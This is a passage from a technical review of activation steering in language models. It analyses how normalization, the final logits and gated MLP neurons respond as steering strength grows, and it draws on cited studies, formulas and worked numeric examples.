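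These quantities score answers the researchers supplied, not text the model wrote, so a strong preference for the positive answer can persist at steering strengths where the model would produce neither answer. Utility also gives no credit for a good answer that is worded differently. When the reference answers are long, their probabilities are tiny, so utility is close to the log-probability of the more likely one. A fall in utility then closely resembles a rise in cross-entropy on the reference answers.

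To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues turn to their manifold assumptions. They call the reliability with which later layers decode a steered activation its validity, and model its decay away from the manifold with a formula, written here with slightly different symbols:

```
D(α)       = (1 + (α − α₀)²/c)^(−k)
preference = (sα + β)·D(α) + b
utility    = β_u·D_u(α) + b_u
```

Here α₀ is the coefficient at which the steered activation meets the manifold, c sets how far validity extends from there, and k sets how quickly it decays. All three have separate values for positive and negative coefficients. Preference is linear in the coefficient, with slope s, while D stays close to 1.

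The curves fit closely, with R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.95 for most combinations of model, data and method. For difference-of-means vectors, R² was between 0.95 and 0.99 for preference and between 0.97 and 0.99 for utility. The formula fit about as well when steering edited the model's weights by varying amounts instead of adding a vector.

But the curve is very flexible. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants, or eight once its two halves have to meet at zero. Far from zero, the part that depends on α behaves like α^(1−2k), so the curve can keep rising if k is below one half, settle at a new height if k equals one half, or return to b if k is above one half.

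The same formula also follows from a mechanism that involves no manifold at all. Suppose that the model normalizes the stream straight after the push, dividing it by its length, and that a linear readout w then acts on the result:

```
w·(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖  =  (w·h + α·w·v)·D(α) / ‖h⊥‖
```

Here h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to v, and D is the decay formula above with k = 1/2, α₀ = −h·v/‖v‖² and c = ‖h⊥‖²/‖v‖². This is the preference formula with b = 0, and a readout perpendicular to v gives the utility formula. If h and v are perpendicular, the response falls 10% short of the straight line at a relative dose of about 0.5. Real models have many layers between the steered layer and the final normalization, so normalization may contribute to the effect but does not fully explain it. The fitted constants could help distinguish the two accounts. Values of k near 1/2, with c near ‖h⊥‖²/‖v‖²,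 would point to normalization.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the constants carry over to new questions by fitting curves on training questions and applying them unchanged to held-out ones. The utility curves for steering vectors mostly still fitted well, but the preference curves were less reliable. For the difference-of-means vector in the Gemma model, R² was 0.99 on power-seeking, 0.75 on AxBench and −0.14 on psychopathy. A negative value means the curve did worse than a flat line at the average. For one kind of weight edit in the Qwen model, R² was −12. The general shape seems reliable, but the constants can depend heavily on the questions, which makes it harder to interpret them as distances to a fixed surface.

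### Single layers

The claim about layers is that a block's Jacobian, computed at one activation, also describes the block's response at others. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested this in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* because their steering method depends on it. The method computes each block's Jacobian once, at an average activation, and uses these Jacobians to calculate a correction at each layer that brings the activation's projection on the steering direction to a chosen value.

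Researchers computed Jacobians at 50 activations per layer in Gemma 2 2B and compared them in pairs. Their similarity score, from 0 to 1, compares the few output directions in which each Jacobian produces its largest responses. On unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. On prompts about a single concept, clouds, the middle layers scored about 0.5. A layer's response to small changes in its input is therefore similar, but far from identical, across ordinary activations. It varies most in the middle layers, where many researchers steer.

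The score compares the directions in which a layer's output moves, but not the input directions that cause the movement. Two Jacobians could therefore score highly even if a given steering vector had a large effect through one and almost none through the other.

Skifstad and colleagues also measured the linearization error directly. For a deviation δ from a reference activation z̄, the error of a block φ is

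```
r(δ) = φ(z̄ + δ) − φ(z̄) − Jδ,      with  ‖r(δ)‖ ≤ (K/2)·‖δ‖²
```

They estimated K for each layer as the largest value of 2‖r‖/‖δ‖² in a sample of runs. They then added up the errors through the network, allowing for how later layers enlarge or shrink earlier errors. In ten runs, the actual deviation stayed below the resulting bound at every layer.

This checks the bound, which can hold even when the error is large. The test conditions were also fairly gentle. The deviations were differences between two prompts' activations, and a controller meant to reduce them acted at every layer. Ordinary steering with a large α makes a bigger change in one direction without such correction, so each layer's errors pass into the next.

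This success gives some indirect support for the linear approximation. In Gemma 2 2B, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.2% with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge, although perplexity rose from 9.0 to 12.3. But feedback can make up for a poor model of the system it controls, and a simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reached 0.8%. The linear approximation seems accurate enough to improve a controller, but that takes less accuracy than predicting the effect of one large push.

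### Activation plateaus

The claim that the whole network responds linearly to steering is least accurate at small doses. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel described "activation plateaus" in GPT-2, and Janiak and colleagues described similar "stable regions" in the residual stream. Small perturbations around an ordinary activation have little effect on later layers. Later work found that this insensitivity is more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement.

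On a plateau the slope ‖Jv̂‖ is small, so the linear approximation predicts only a small part of the response to larger pushes. The response starts nearly flat and then climbs, whereas a linear response would grow in proportion to the push from the start. The plateau need not be perfectly flat, since the push stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far an activation has to move to leave its plateau. They rotated the activation towards a chosen direction and kept its length fixed, so that changes in length would not affect the results. By default, they rotated the activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They took the median over 30 anchor prompts, each five tokens of web text. The plateau-breaking angle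 is the rotation at which this distance passes a threshold. When comparing two directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance reached along the less responsive one.

They wanted to know whether the network treats some directions specially. If it reacts to individual features and suppresses everything else as noise, a rotation towards one feature should break the plateau sooner than a rotation towards a mixture of two. They measured the angle θ for mixtures of two directions in varying proportions, set by φ, and fitted

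```
(sin θ·cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ·sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1
```

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles for the two pure directions. With p = 2, mixtures break the plateau as easily as pure directions, once each direction is scaled by its own sensitivity. With a larger p, mixtures have to go further.

The median exponent in Gemma 2 9B was 2.30 for contrastive directions (differences of means, like those used for steering) and 2.02 for random ones. Differences between randomly paired activations, which have the same general statistics as contrastive directions but no shared meaning, also gave 2.02. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily towards 2. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

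The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture needs a sin θ about 5% larger than a pure direction does. If the network responded to each direction entirely separately, sin θ would need to be 41% larger. The exponent describes how two directions combine, not how the response grows with the dose. The method does not determine the shape of the dose-response curve.

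Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign of error correction, in which the network removes interference between features that share the same dimensions. They acknowledge that the plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness learned in training, or that later layers could be returning slightly displaced activations to a manifold. The measurements don't show which explanation is right, but under any of them the later layers would counteract small pushes and fail to counteract large ones.

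### How a plateau and a straight line can occur together

In Gemma 2 9B, Xu and colleagues found that log-odds rise linearly from zero as steering gets stronger, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that later activations hardly change at first. The two results are compatible, for several possible reasons.

The experiments intervened at different depths. A push at layer 2 passes through 38 layers before the measurement at layer 40, while a push at layer 20 would pass through only 20. Plateaus grow with the number of layers between the push and the measurement, so the response to a push at layer 20 should be less flat.

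A small movement can also change the log-odds substantially. Suppose a final normalized activation has 4,096 coordinates, and so a length of about 64, and the rows of W for two answers differ by a vector of length 2. Moving the activation by 1% of its length along that difference changes the log-odds by 0.64 × 2 = 1.28, which multiplies the odds by 3.6. On a plot of total distance, this movement could look like no response.

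Averaging over prompts may also make the effect look linear. Suppose the log-odds on each prompt stay flat and then jump, but at a different coefficient for each prompt. If those coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the average rises linearly over that range, although no single prompt responds linearly. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages, and note that it fits averages better than it fits the raw data.

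Plotting the log-odds and the distance moved for individual prompts, with the same vector at the same layer, would show how much each of these contributes. If the log-odds jumped on single prompts, the best coefficient would differ from prompt to prompt, and a straight average line would be a poor guide to how hard any one prompt can be steered.

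## How normalization turns a growing push into a fixed output

In most current language models, attention, the MLP and the unembedding all work on normalized copies of the residual stream. As α grows, the vector they receive turns towards v without getting longer. Once it points almost exactly along v, increasing α further changes very little.

### A push becomes a rotation

The usual method of normalization is RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed as a simpler form of the older LayerNorm:

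```
Norm(h) = √d · (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ γ
```

Here γ is a list of d weights learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate. Multiplying h by a positive number leaves Norm(h) unchanged.

Suppose that v is perpendicular to h and α is positive. The steered activation then has length ‖h‖√(1 + g²), and dividing by that length gives

```
(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖  =  ĥ · 1/√(1 + g²)  +  v̂ · g/√(1 + g²)
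```

where ĥ and v̂ are h and v scaled to length one. The number multiplying v̂ is the cosine between the steered activation and v. The number multiplying ĥ is the share of the original signal that is left. The squares of the two add up to one, so the steering signal can grow only at the expense of the original signal.

| Relative dose g | Cosine with v | Share of the original signal | Rise in cosine per unit of extra dose |
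|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.008 |

At small doses, the cosine rises in proportion to g, while the original signal shrinks by only about g²/2. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) set its doses at about 15% of the activation's length, a range that earlier work had found effective. At that dose, the cosine is 0.15 and 99% of the original signal remains. The tradeoff is much worse at large doses, where going from a dose of 2 to a dose of 5 raises the cosine by only a tenth but cuts the original signal by more than half.

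Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, checked the formula by using the output directions of single MLP neurons as v. A neuron's output direction is the fixed vector that it adds multiples of to the stream. In six architectures, the cosines, averaged over eight neurons per model, matched the formula to two decimal places and differed between models by at most 0.02 at any dose. The formula follows from geometry when v and h are perpendicular, so the measurements mainly confirm that these vectors start out close to perpendicular, as we would expect of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

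Some vectors do not start out perpendicular. If the cosine between h and v is c before steering, then afterwards it is

```
(c + g) / √(1 + 2cg + g²)
```

For two of Liu's neurons, c was 0.36 and 0.24. Difference-of-means vectors may often have a c well away from zero, because they point from one group of activations to another. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activations from two contrasting sets of prompts were aligned in opposite ways with a refusal direction. The same dose then has unequal effects. A dose of 0.5 brings an activation with c = 0.36 to a cosine of 0.68, but one with c = −0.36 to only 0.15. At a dose of 5, both reach about 0.98.

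If the later layers respond mainly to direction, lengthening the activation should make little difference. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* compared ordinary steering with a version that rescales each steered activation to its original length. Both versions give the next block the same normalized input, and they behaved very similarly at every steering strength.

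Length still matters, because later blocks add their output to the unnormalized stream, and a given addition rotates a long vector less than a short one. The same study also fixed the cosine with v at 0.7 and varied only the length. Making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the intended effect. The study suggests this is because a longer activation has more room for other information, but the extra length may instead dilute whatever the later blocks add in response to a distorted input.

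### Why the prompt drops out

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved how the logits behave as α grows without limit. The final normalization receives h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the total contribution of the later blocks. The proof shows that R(α) grows more slowly than αv.

1. The normalized input to attention or the MLP has a maximum length, √d times the largest weight in γ, whatever α is. As *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out, the outputs of RMSNorm all lie on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on γ.
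2. Bounded inputs give bounded outputs. Attention multiplies its inputs by fixed matrices and takes weighted averages, and an average is never longer than the longest vector in it. The MLP is a continuous function, and a continuous function cannot grow without limit on such a set of inputs.
3. Only finitely many blocks follow the injection, so R(α) is never longer than some constant C.
4. Normalization ignores positive factors, so dividing the stream by α changes nothing: Norm(h + αv + R(α)) = Norm(v + (h + R(α))/α). The length of (h + R(α))/α is at most (‖h‖ + C)/α, which goes to zero.

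The logits therefore have a limit in each direction:

```
y(α) → W · Norm(v)     as α → +∞
y(α) → W · Norm(−v)    as α → −∞
```

Neither h nor R(α) appears on the right-hand side, so in the limit the model gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt.

The bound on R(α) also limits how large a push the later layers can undo. Activation plateaus suggest that later layers counteract small pushes. To cancel a push completely, they would have to add −αv, which they can't do once α‖v‖ exceeds C. The proof gives no value for C, and the layers may well stop compensating long before that limit.

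How quickly the logits approach their limit depends on the size of the push relative to everything else in the final stream, including what the later blocks add. The rest of the stream can be far larger than the activation at the injection layer. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that activation variance grows exponentially with depth in the standard design.

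Suppose h has length 10 at the injection point and is perpendicular to v, and the later blocks together add a vector of length 90 that is perpendicular to both. At a relative dose of 2, the push has length 20. The input to the next block then has a cosine of 0.89 with v, but the stream at the final normalization has a cosine of only 0.22. Reaching 0.89 there would take a relative dose of about 18. So the blocks just after the injection can receive an input that is mostly v while the logits are still far from their limit.

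### Conditions and exceptions

The theorem assumes that every position receives a nonzero vector, because it describes the logits at every position. Its conclusion still holds for any single steered position, since the bound on R(α) there doesn't depend on whether other positions are steered. A position that doesn't receive the vector has no αv term, so its logits need not approach W · Norm(v). If a researcher adds the vector only to the prompt, the theorem therefore covers the first generated token but not later ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested steering only the last position, and again a few tokens, many of them related to the concept, dominated at large α.

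LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes this step as removing the component along the vector whose coordinates are all equal. The subtraction would completely remove a steering vector that pointed exactly along that direction, but a vector computed from real activations is very unlikely to point exactly that way.

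Models also differ in where they normalize. Writing F for either attention or the MLP, the main designs are as follows, with examples from *LayerRoPE* (2026):

```
Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-OSS      h + F(Norm(h))
Gemma 2, GLM-4                 h + Norm(F(Norm(h)))
OLMo 2                         h + Norm(F(h))
```

The proof also holds for Gemma 2 and GLM-4, where the bound is easier to calculate. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that normalizing the output confines each contribution to an ellipsoid determined by the learned weights, so the size of the activations grows at most linearly with depth.

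The first step of the proof does not hold for OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the model's technical report, describes attention and MLP layers that take the stream without normalizing it first, so their inputs grow with α. The model normalizes their outputs instead, which still keeps R(α) bounded. The logits have the same limit as long as a normalization precedes the unembedding. The original 2017 transformer is a real exception because it normalizes the stream itself after each addition, so αv does not reach the final layer at full size.

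Liu measured the effect of output normalization in Gemma 3 4B by forcing single neurons to fixed values. At values up to 80, the cosine between the residual stream and the neuron's output direction never exceeded 0.19, because the model rescales the MLP's whole output before adding it to the stream. In a Llama and a Qwen model, which lack this step, forcing neurons the same way produced cosines of 0.9 and above. A steering vector bypasses this limit because the researcher adds it directly to the stream, and steering Gemma this way also produced a cosine of about 0.9.

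### Why cross-entropy levels off

The quadratic rise in cross-entropy near α = 0 can't continue at large α, because the model's predictions approach a fixed distribution q. If f(z) is the frequency of token z in the test text, then

```
CE(α) → −Σ f(z) · log q(z)      with  q = softmax(W · Norm(v))
```

Normalization bounds every logit, so no token's probability falls to zero and the sum is finite. In the simplified model, which has no normalization, the log-probabilities of most tokens fall without limit.

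The best prediction that ignores the context gives each token its overall frequency f(z), so no steering vector can have a plateau below the cross-entropy of that prediction. Most will have a much higher plateau. If q puts nearly all its probability on a few words, the plateau can even be higher than the cross-entropy of guessing uniformly, which is 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the plateau at large positive and negative α, whether they steered early, middle or late layers. This agrees with the theorem, but it is only indirect evidence that the prompt no longer affects the output. Cross-entropy would also level off if the model's predictions stopped changing with α but still differed between prompts. Comparing the predictions after unrelated prompts at the same large α would distinguish these two cases. They also found that steering with a vector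 for evil lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model at the limit would answer every question with the same letter and score about 25% on a test with four options.

### The words that dominate

In the limit, the logit of a token is the product of its row in W with Norm(v). The most likely tokens are then those whose rows point most strongly along the normalized steering vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded the ten most likely next tokens at α = 200 and listed examples that are whole words:

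| Target concept | Some of the most likely next tokens at α = 200 |
|---|---|
| Joy | feeling, happiness, ecstatic, joyful, laughter |
| Depression | discomfort, sadness, emotional, despair |
| Evil | horrifying, destruction, terror, murderous |
| Mathematics | algebra, infinite, geometric, Pythagorean |
| Medicine | cardiovascular, neurological, clinical, patients |
| Apathy | okay, yeah, whatnot, probably |
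| Lying | absurd, ridiculous, thieves, truth |

These are selected examples from several models, so they don't show how often the dominant tokens fit the concept. The fit was good for vectors from middle and late layers and worse for early ones. This makes sense because the limit applies the unembedding directly to v, skipping the layers that would normally process it. An early-layer vector can represent joy without pointing towards the rows of W for words about joy, because later layers would normally turn it into those words.

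Large negative coefficients don't produce the opposite concept either. At α = −200, none of the dominant tokens were related to the target. With RMSNorm, Norm(−v) = −Norm(v), so in the limit the ranking of tokens reverses. The tokens that match a joy vector worst may have nothing to do with sadness.

At working strengths, the layers after the steered one have much more influence on the output than they do as the push grows without limit, when what they add no longer affects the logits. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for reasoning at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the average change each one caused in the final layer's activations. Vectors added at most layers before the last caused similar changes, while the vector added at the last layer caused a different one. The layers in between seem to turn pushes at different depths into much the same output.

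### The breakdown comes long before the limit

Text becomes incoherent at much smaller doses than those the theorem addresses. In Liu's experiments, output collapsed at average doses of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 in Llama and Qwen models and at 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B. For a perpendicular vector, a dose of 1.5 leaves 55% of the original signal in the next block's input, and a dose of 0.31 leaves 96%. Loss of the original signal therefore cannot explain the collapse in Gemma.

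By comparison, Taimeskhanov and colleagues raised α as high as 2,000 in one set of runs, using steering vectors of length one. At the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where activations have an average length of 11.6, that would be a relative dose of about 170.

The breakdown, unlike the limit, also depends on which positions receive the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set a maximum steering factor for each choice of positions, based on when the output became corrupted.

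| Positions steered | Maximum factor, Gemma | Maximum factor, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

As the steering factor grows, the first generated token's distribution approaches the same limit whether steering covers the whole prompt or only its last token, because both add the vector at the position that predicts that token. But the model tolerates a steering factor 10 to 16 times larger when only the last prompt token is steered. Steering many prompt positions probably does extra damage through attention, since every later token can attend to all of them.

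At steering strengths where text breaks down, R(α) can still make up most of the final stream, as in the invented example. The theorem limits the size of R(α) but not its direction. The words the model produces therefore depend largely on what the MLP and attention layers add when their inputs have turned partway towards v.

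## What a strong push does to the MLP layers

After the injection, steering turns the input to an MLP layer towards v without making it longer. How the layer responds depends on its nonlinear functions. In current language models, these functions saturate only for negative inputs, meaning that beyond some point a more negative input no longer changes the output. The common picture that they saturate for any large input is true of older functions such as tanh, which levels off on both sides.

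### Functions that flatten on one side

The two usual choices are

```
SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)       with  sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))
GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both functions multiply z by a factor that rises from 0 to 1.

| Input z | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
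| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 5.99 | 6.00 |

For negative inputs, both functions dip slightly below zero and then return toward it. For large positive inputs, they are almost equal to z and grow without limit. This growth can cause problems in training. *PowLU* (2026) reports very large activation values in language models that use SiLU in their MLPs, and proposes a replacement that limits them.

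### Gated neurons

In GPT-2, each MLP neuron computes one number from the layer's input x and applies GELU to it. Most newer models use gated neurons, which compute two numbers and multiply them:

```
a_gate = w_gate · x            a_up = w_up · x
neuron output = SiLU(a_gate) · a_up

MLP(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )
```

Here x is the normalized stream, and the columns of W_down are the neurons' output directions. This design is called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated design, with Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces SiLU with GELU.

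When the gate input a_gate is well below zero, the gate is closed and the neuron adds almost nothing. When it is well above zero, the gate is open and the output can be strongly positive or negative, depending on the sign of the up input a_up. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that slightly negative gate inputs matter too. SiLU is slightly negative for these inputs, so the neuron's output is small and has the opposite sign to a_up.

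When a_gate is large and positive, the output is close to a_gate · a_up, so doubling both a_gate and a_up quadruples the output. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes an extreme case of this in Llama 2 7B. At a few token positions, some coordinates of the residual stream become far larger than all the others, mainly because some MLP layers act as a "directional quadratic amplifier". This happens only when the normalized input is very closely aligned with certain directions.

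Normalization, not the activation function, puts an upper limit on a neuron's output, because it limits the length of x and therefore the size of both inputs. In OLMo 2, the MLPs take the unnormalized stream as input, so an open neuron's output can grow in proportion to α² at large α, although the model then normalizes the output of the whole layer.

### The first-order response

For small changes, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, split the response of a gated MLP into two parts:

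```
ΔMLP ≈ W_down [ SiLU'(a_gate) ⊙ a_up ⊙ (W_gate Δx)      gated path
              + SiLU(a_gate) ⊙ (W_up Δx) ]              un-gated path
```

The gated path is the effect of opening or closing the gate while the up input stays fixed, and the un-gated path is the effect of changing the up input while the gate stays fixed. Δx is the change in the normalized input, so a push on the residual stream must first be multiplied by the Jacobian of the normalization. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of how models search for answers in long chains of reasoning, independently derives the same formula.

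The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change. For one neuron, the largest of these are

```
SiLU'(a_gate) · Δa_gate · Δa_up  +  ½ · SiLU''(a_gate) · a_up · (Δa_gate)²
```

The first term comes from the multiplication and would be there even if SiLU were linear. It matters most when a push changes both the gate and up inputs of the same neuron. This may be common with steering vectors. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, and a vector for that concept would change both inputs.

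The second term comes from the bend in SiLU, which is sharpest at zero, so the approximation is also poor for neurons whose gate is about to open. If a gate is firmly closed, both paths are close to zero and the formula predicts no response. That prediction holds until the push is large enough to open the gate.

Liu found that first derivatives can poorly predict the effect of a larger push. Each derivative measured how much a behaviour, such as refusing a request, would respond to a small change in one neuron. The neurons that controlled the behaviour under larger changes had derivatives near zero. Ranking neurons by derivative identified none of four such neurons, while comparing neuron activity on contrasting prompts identified all four. The derivatives depend on all the later layers, so the result doesn't show how much of the error comes from the MLPs.

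### One neuron from start to saturation

The rotation formula for normalized activations gives the inputs of a single neuron at any dose. Let a₀ be the neuron's gate or up input before steering, and s the value that input would have if x were Norm(v), the normalized steering vector. If v is perpendicular to the stream, then

```
a(g) = (a₀ + g·s) / √(1 + g²)
```

This leaves out anything that attention adds between the injection and the MLP. In an invented example, a neuron has a gate input of −1 and an up input of 0.5 before steering, and s is 3 for the gate and 2 for the up input.

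| Relative dose g | Gate input | Up input | Output | Output predicted from the slope at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.37 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 2.01 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.01 | 4.07 | −0.99 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 2.06 | 5.31 | −2.28 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.72 | |

At zero dose, the gated path contributes 0.11 per unit of dose and the un-gated path −0.54, so the slope is −0.43. The un-gated path is negative because SiLU(−1) is negative, so a larger up input at first makes the output more negative. But the push also opens the gate. The output falls to −0.16 at a dose of about 0.11, then rises and crosses zero at a dose of one third. The linear prediction is poor even at small doses. At 0.1 it predicts a fall of 0.043, but the true fall is 0.027, and by 0.5 it has the wrong sign.

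The output rises fastest just below a dose of 1, then levels off because normalization stops the neuron's inputs from growing. SiLU is nearly linear by then. At a dose of 1.5, near the point where Liu's Llama and Qwen models collapsed, the output is 3.30, which is 58% of its limit, and it is still rising. If real neurons behave like this one, text breaks down while their outputs are still changing quickly, well before they saturate.

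A large negative coefficient does not produce the opposite output. The inputs approach −3 and −2, and the output approaches SiLU(−3) · (−2) = 0.28, which is also positive. This is true of every SwiGLU neuron, because sigmoid(a) + sigmoid(−a) = 1, which gives

```
SiLU(a)·b + SiLU(−a)·(−b) = a·b
```

The two terms on the left are the outputs for opposite inputs, and both have the sign of a·b. In the example they are 5.72 and 0.28, which add up to 6. The same identity holds for GELU neurons. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses identities of this kind to recover the weights of an MLP layer from its outputs. For steering, the identity means that very strong pushes along v and −v move each neuron's output to the same side of zero, though usually by different amounts.

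### From one neuron to a whole layer

As the steering strength grows, each gate approaches a fixed state, open if w_gate · Norm(v) is positive and closed if it is negative. The layer's output approaches MLP(Norm(v)), which is the same vector for every prompt. This takes a stronger push in later layers, where the rest of the residual stream is usually larger.

If two prompts give a neuron different gate inputs, steering both at the same dose shrinks the difference between those inputs, along with the rest of the original signal. The difference between the neuron's outputs eventually disappears too, but it can grow first. For example, suppose a second prompt gives the invented neuron a gate input of −2 instead of −1, with the same up input. Before steering, the gate is nearly closed on both prompts, and the outputs differ by 0.02. They differ by 1.17 at a dose of 1, 0.98 at a dose of 2 and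 0.44 at a dose of 5.

At moderate doses, then, steering can make a neuron respond strongly to differences between prompts that it would normally ignore. *Chaos in reason* gives an approximate formula for how much an MLP layer magnifies a small random change, and the magnification rises with the mean square of the gate outputs. A push that opens many gates should therefore also make the layer more sensitive to everything else in its input. This could damage text at doses where most of the prompt's signal is still present, but this is a derivation that none of the studies described here has tested.

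A strong push also changes which neurons are active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined a neuron in Gemma 3 4B whose outputs on ordinary text were mostly close to zero, with a few very large values when its gate was open. These large values were positive about as often as negative. Neurons like this add a lot to the stream only in particular contexts. A strong enough push would hold some of their gates open in every context and others shut.

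The layer's weights determine whether it then adds to the push or works against it. Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes, in 12 models. Neurons up to the middle layers tended to write more of what they detected, while those in later layers tended to write its opposite. This suggests that earlier layers might amplify a steering vector and later ones might counteract it, though the analysis used only the weights, and a strong push can change which neurons are active.

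A distorted MLP output can noticeably affect the residual stream within a single layer. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the norm of the MLP's output was 40 to 70% of the norm of the residual stream leaving the block.

### Measurements under steering

The invented neuron's rise and levelling-off follow from the formulas. None of the studies described here recorded the gate and up inputs of many real neurons while raising the steering dose, so we don't know how many neurons behave this way or at what doses.

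The closest measurement is in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The researchers added vectors for concepts such as bread to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They tracked the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that reproduce a layer's output from many separate features, each usually inactive.

Features responded to steering strength in two main ways. Some, mostly in layers shortly after the injection, became steadily more active as the push grew in one direction. Others, in later layers, favoured the answer "No". The most influential of these, in layer 45, was most active without steering and became less active as the push grew in either direction, with a correlation of −0.85 between its activation and the size of the push. The study's term for the "No" features is "gates", but they are different from the gates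 inside neurons.

Resetting the top "No" features to their unsteered values, while leaving the injected vector in place, reduced the share of trials in which the model detected the injection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

Dilution could explain a fall on both sides. Normalization shrinks the input to a neuron that reads a direction perpendicular to v by a factor of 1/√(1 + g²), whatever the sign of the push. Two results suggest that dilution is not the only cause. Removing the effect of steering on the earlier features that rise with it roughly doubled the activity of the layer-45 feature at a steering strength of 4, so those features were suppressing it. The fall was also much weaker in the base model, before chat training, even though that model normalizes its activations too.

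The study also tested steering along the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then along its opposite, B − A. Among pairs of concepts that the model could usually detect, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. A linear detector would respond to at most one of them. Gated neurons could respond to both, because their outputs for opposite inputs have the same sign, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused this result.

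These measurements show that MLP features respond nonlinearly to steering and that the response affects behaviour, but they do not show saturation. The model could still answer questions at these strengths, and features that only rise may or may not level off under stronger steering. Transcoders are also likely to be less reliable on activations unlike their training data, which makes them a poor tool for studying very strong pushes.

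Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tested very small pushes in GPT-2 Small, whose neurons have no gates. They added or subtracted a random vector in the stream and trained a linear classifier to tell which from the neurons' outputs. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time at a relative dose of 0.1 and 87% of the time at 0.01. A single MLP's nonlinearity is therefore unlikely to cause activation plateaus by erasing small pushes. At least in this model, the neurons' outputs retain information about the push, so any suppression must happen when the layer combines its neurons or in later layers.

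### How much trained models depend on the positive side

Trained SwiGLU models rely heavily on the part of the gate that has no ceiling. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) call this part the open positive tail in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* They trained language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters and looked at gate inputs above 0.88. In the larger model, only 5% of gate inputs were that high, but the neurons receiving them produced 55% of the layer's total squared neuron output. In the smaller model, 2.7% of inputs were that high, and the neurons receiving them produced 49%.

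They then suppressed the positive tail in the trained models in three ways, without any retraining, and measured the rise in cross-entropy:

| Change to the positive tail | 9 million parameters | 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capping it | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Reducing it smoothly | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Removing it | 0.40 | 0.96 |

A rise of 0.96 multiplies perplexity by 2.6. Capping did much less harm than removal, which suggests that which gates are open matters more than exactly how far they open. This matters for steering because a strong push changes which gates are open. But steering opens some gates and closes others, whereas these interventions only reduced outputs, so we can't use the figures to estimate how much damage a given dose would do.

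Models can also learn to do without the open tail. Ge and colleagues trained matching models with a gate that rises to a peak at 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. These models' cross-entropy was within about 0.1% of the SwiGLU models' at both sizes. Models therefore come to depend on the tail by training with it. Steering both kinds of model at the same relative doses would show whether the open tail contributes to the breakdown. But these models are tiny, and each intervention did more harm in the larger one, so results at this scale may not carry over to models with billions of parameters.

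### Gate flips

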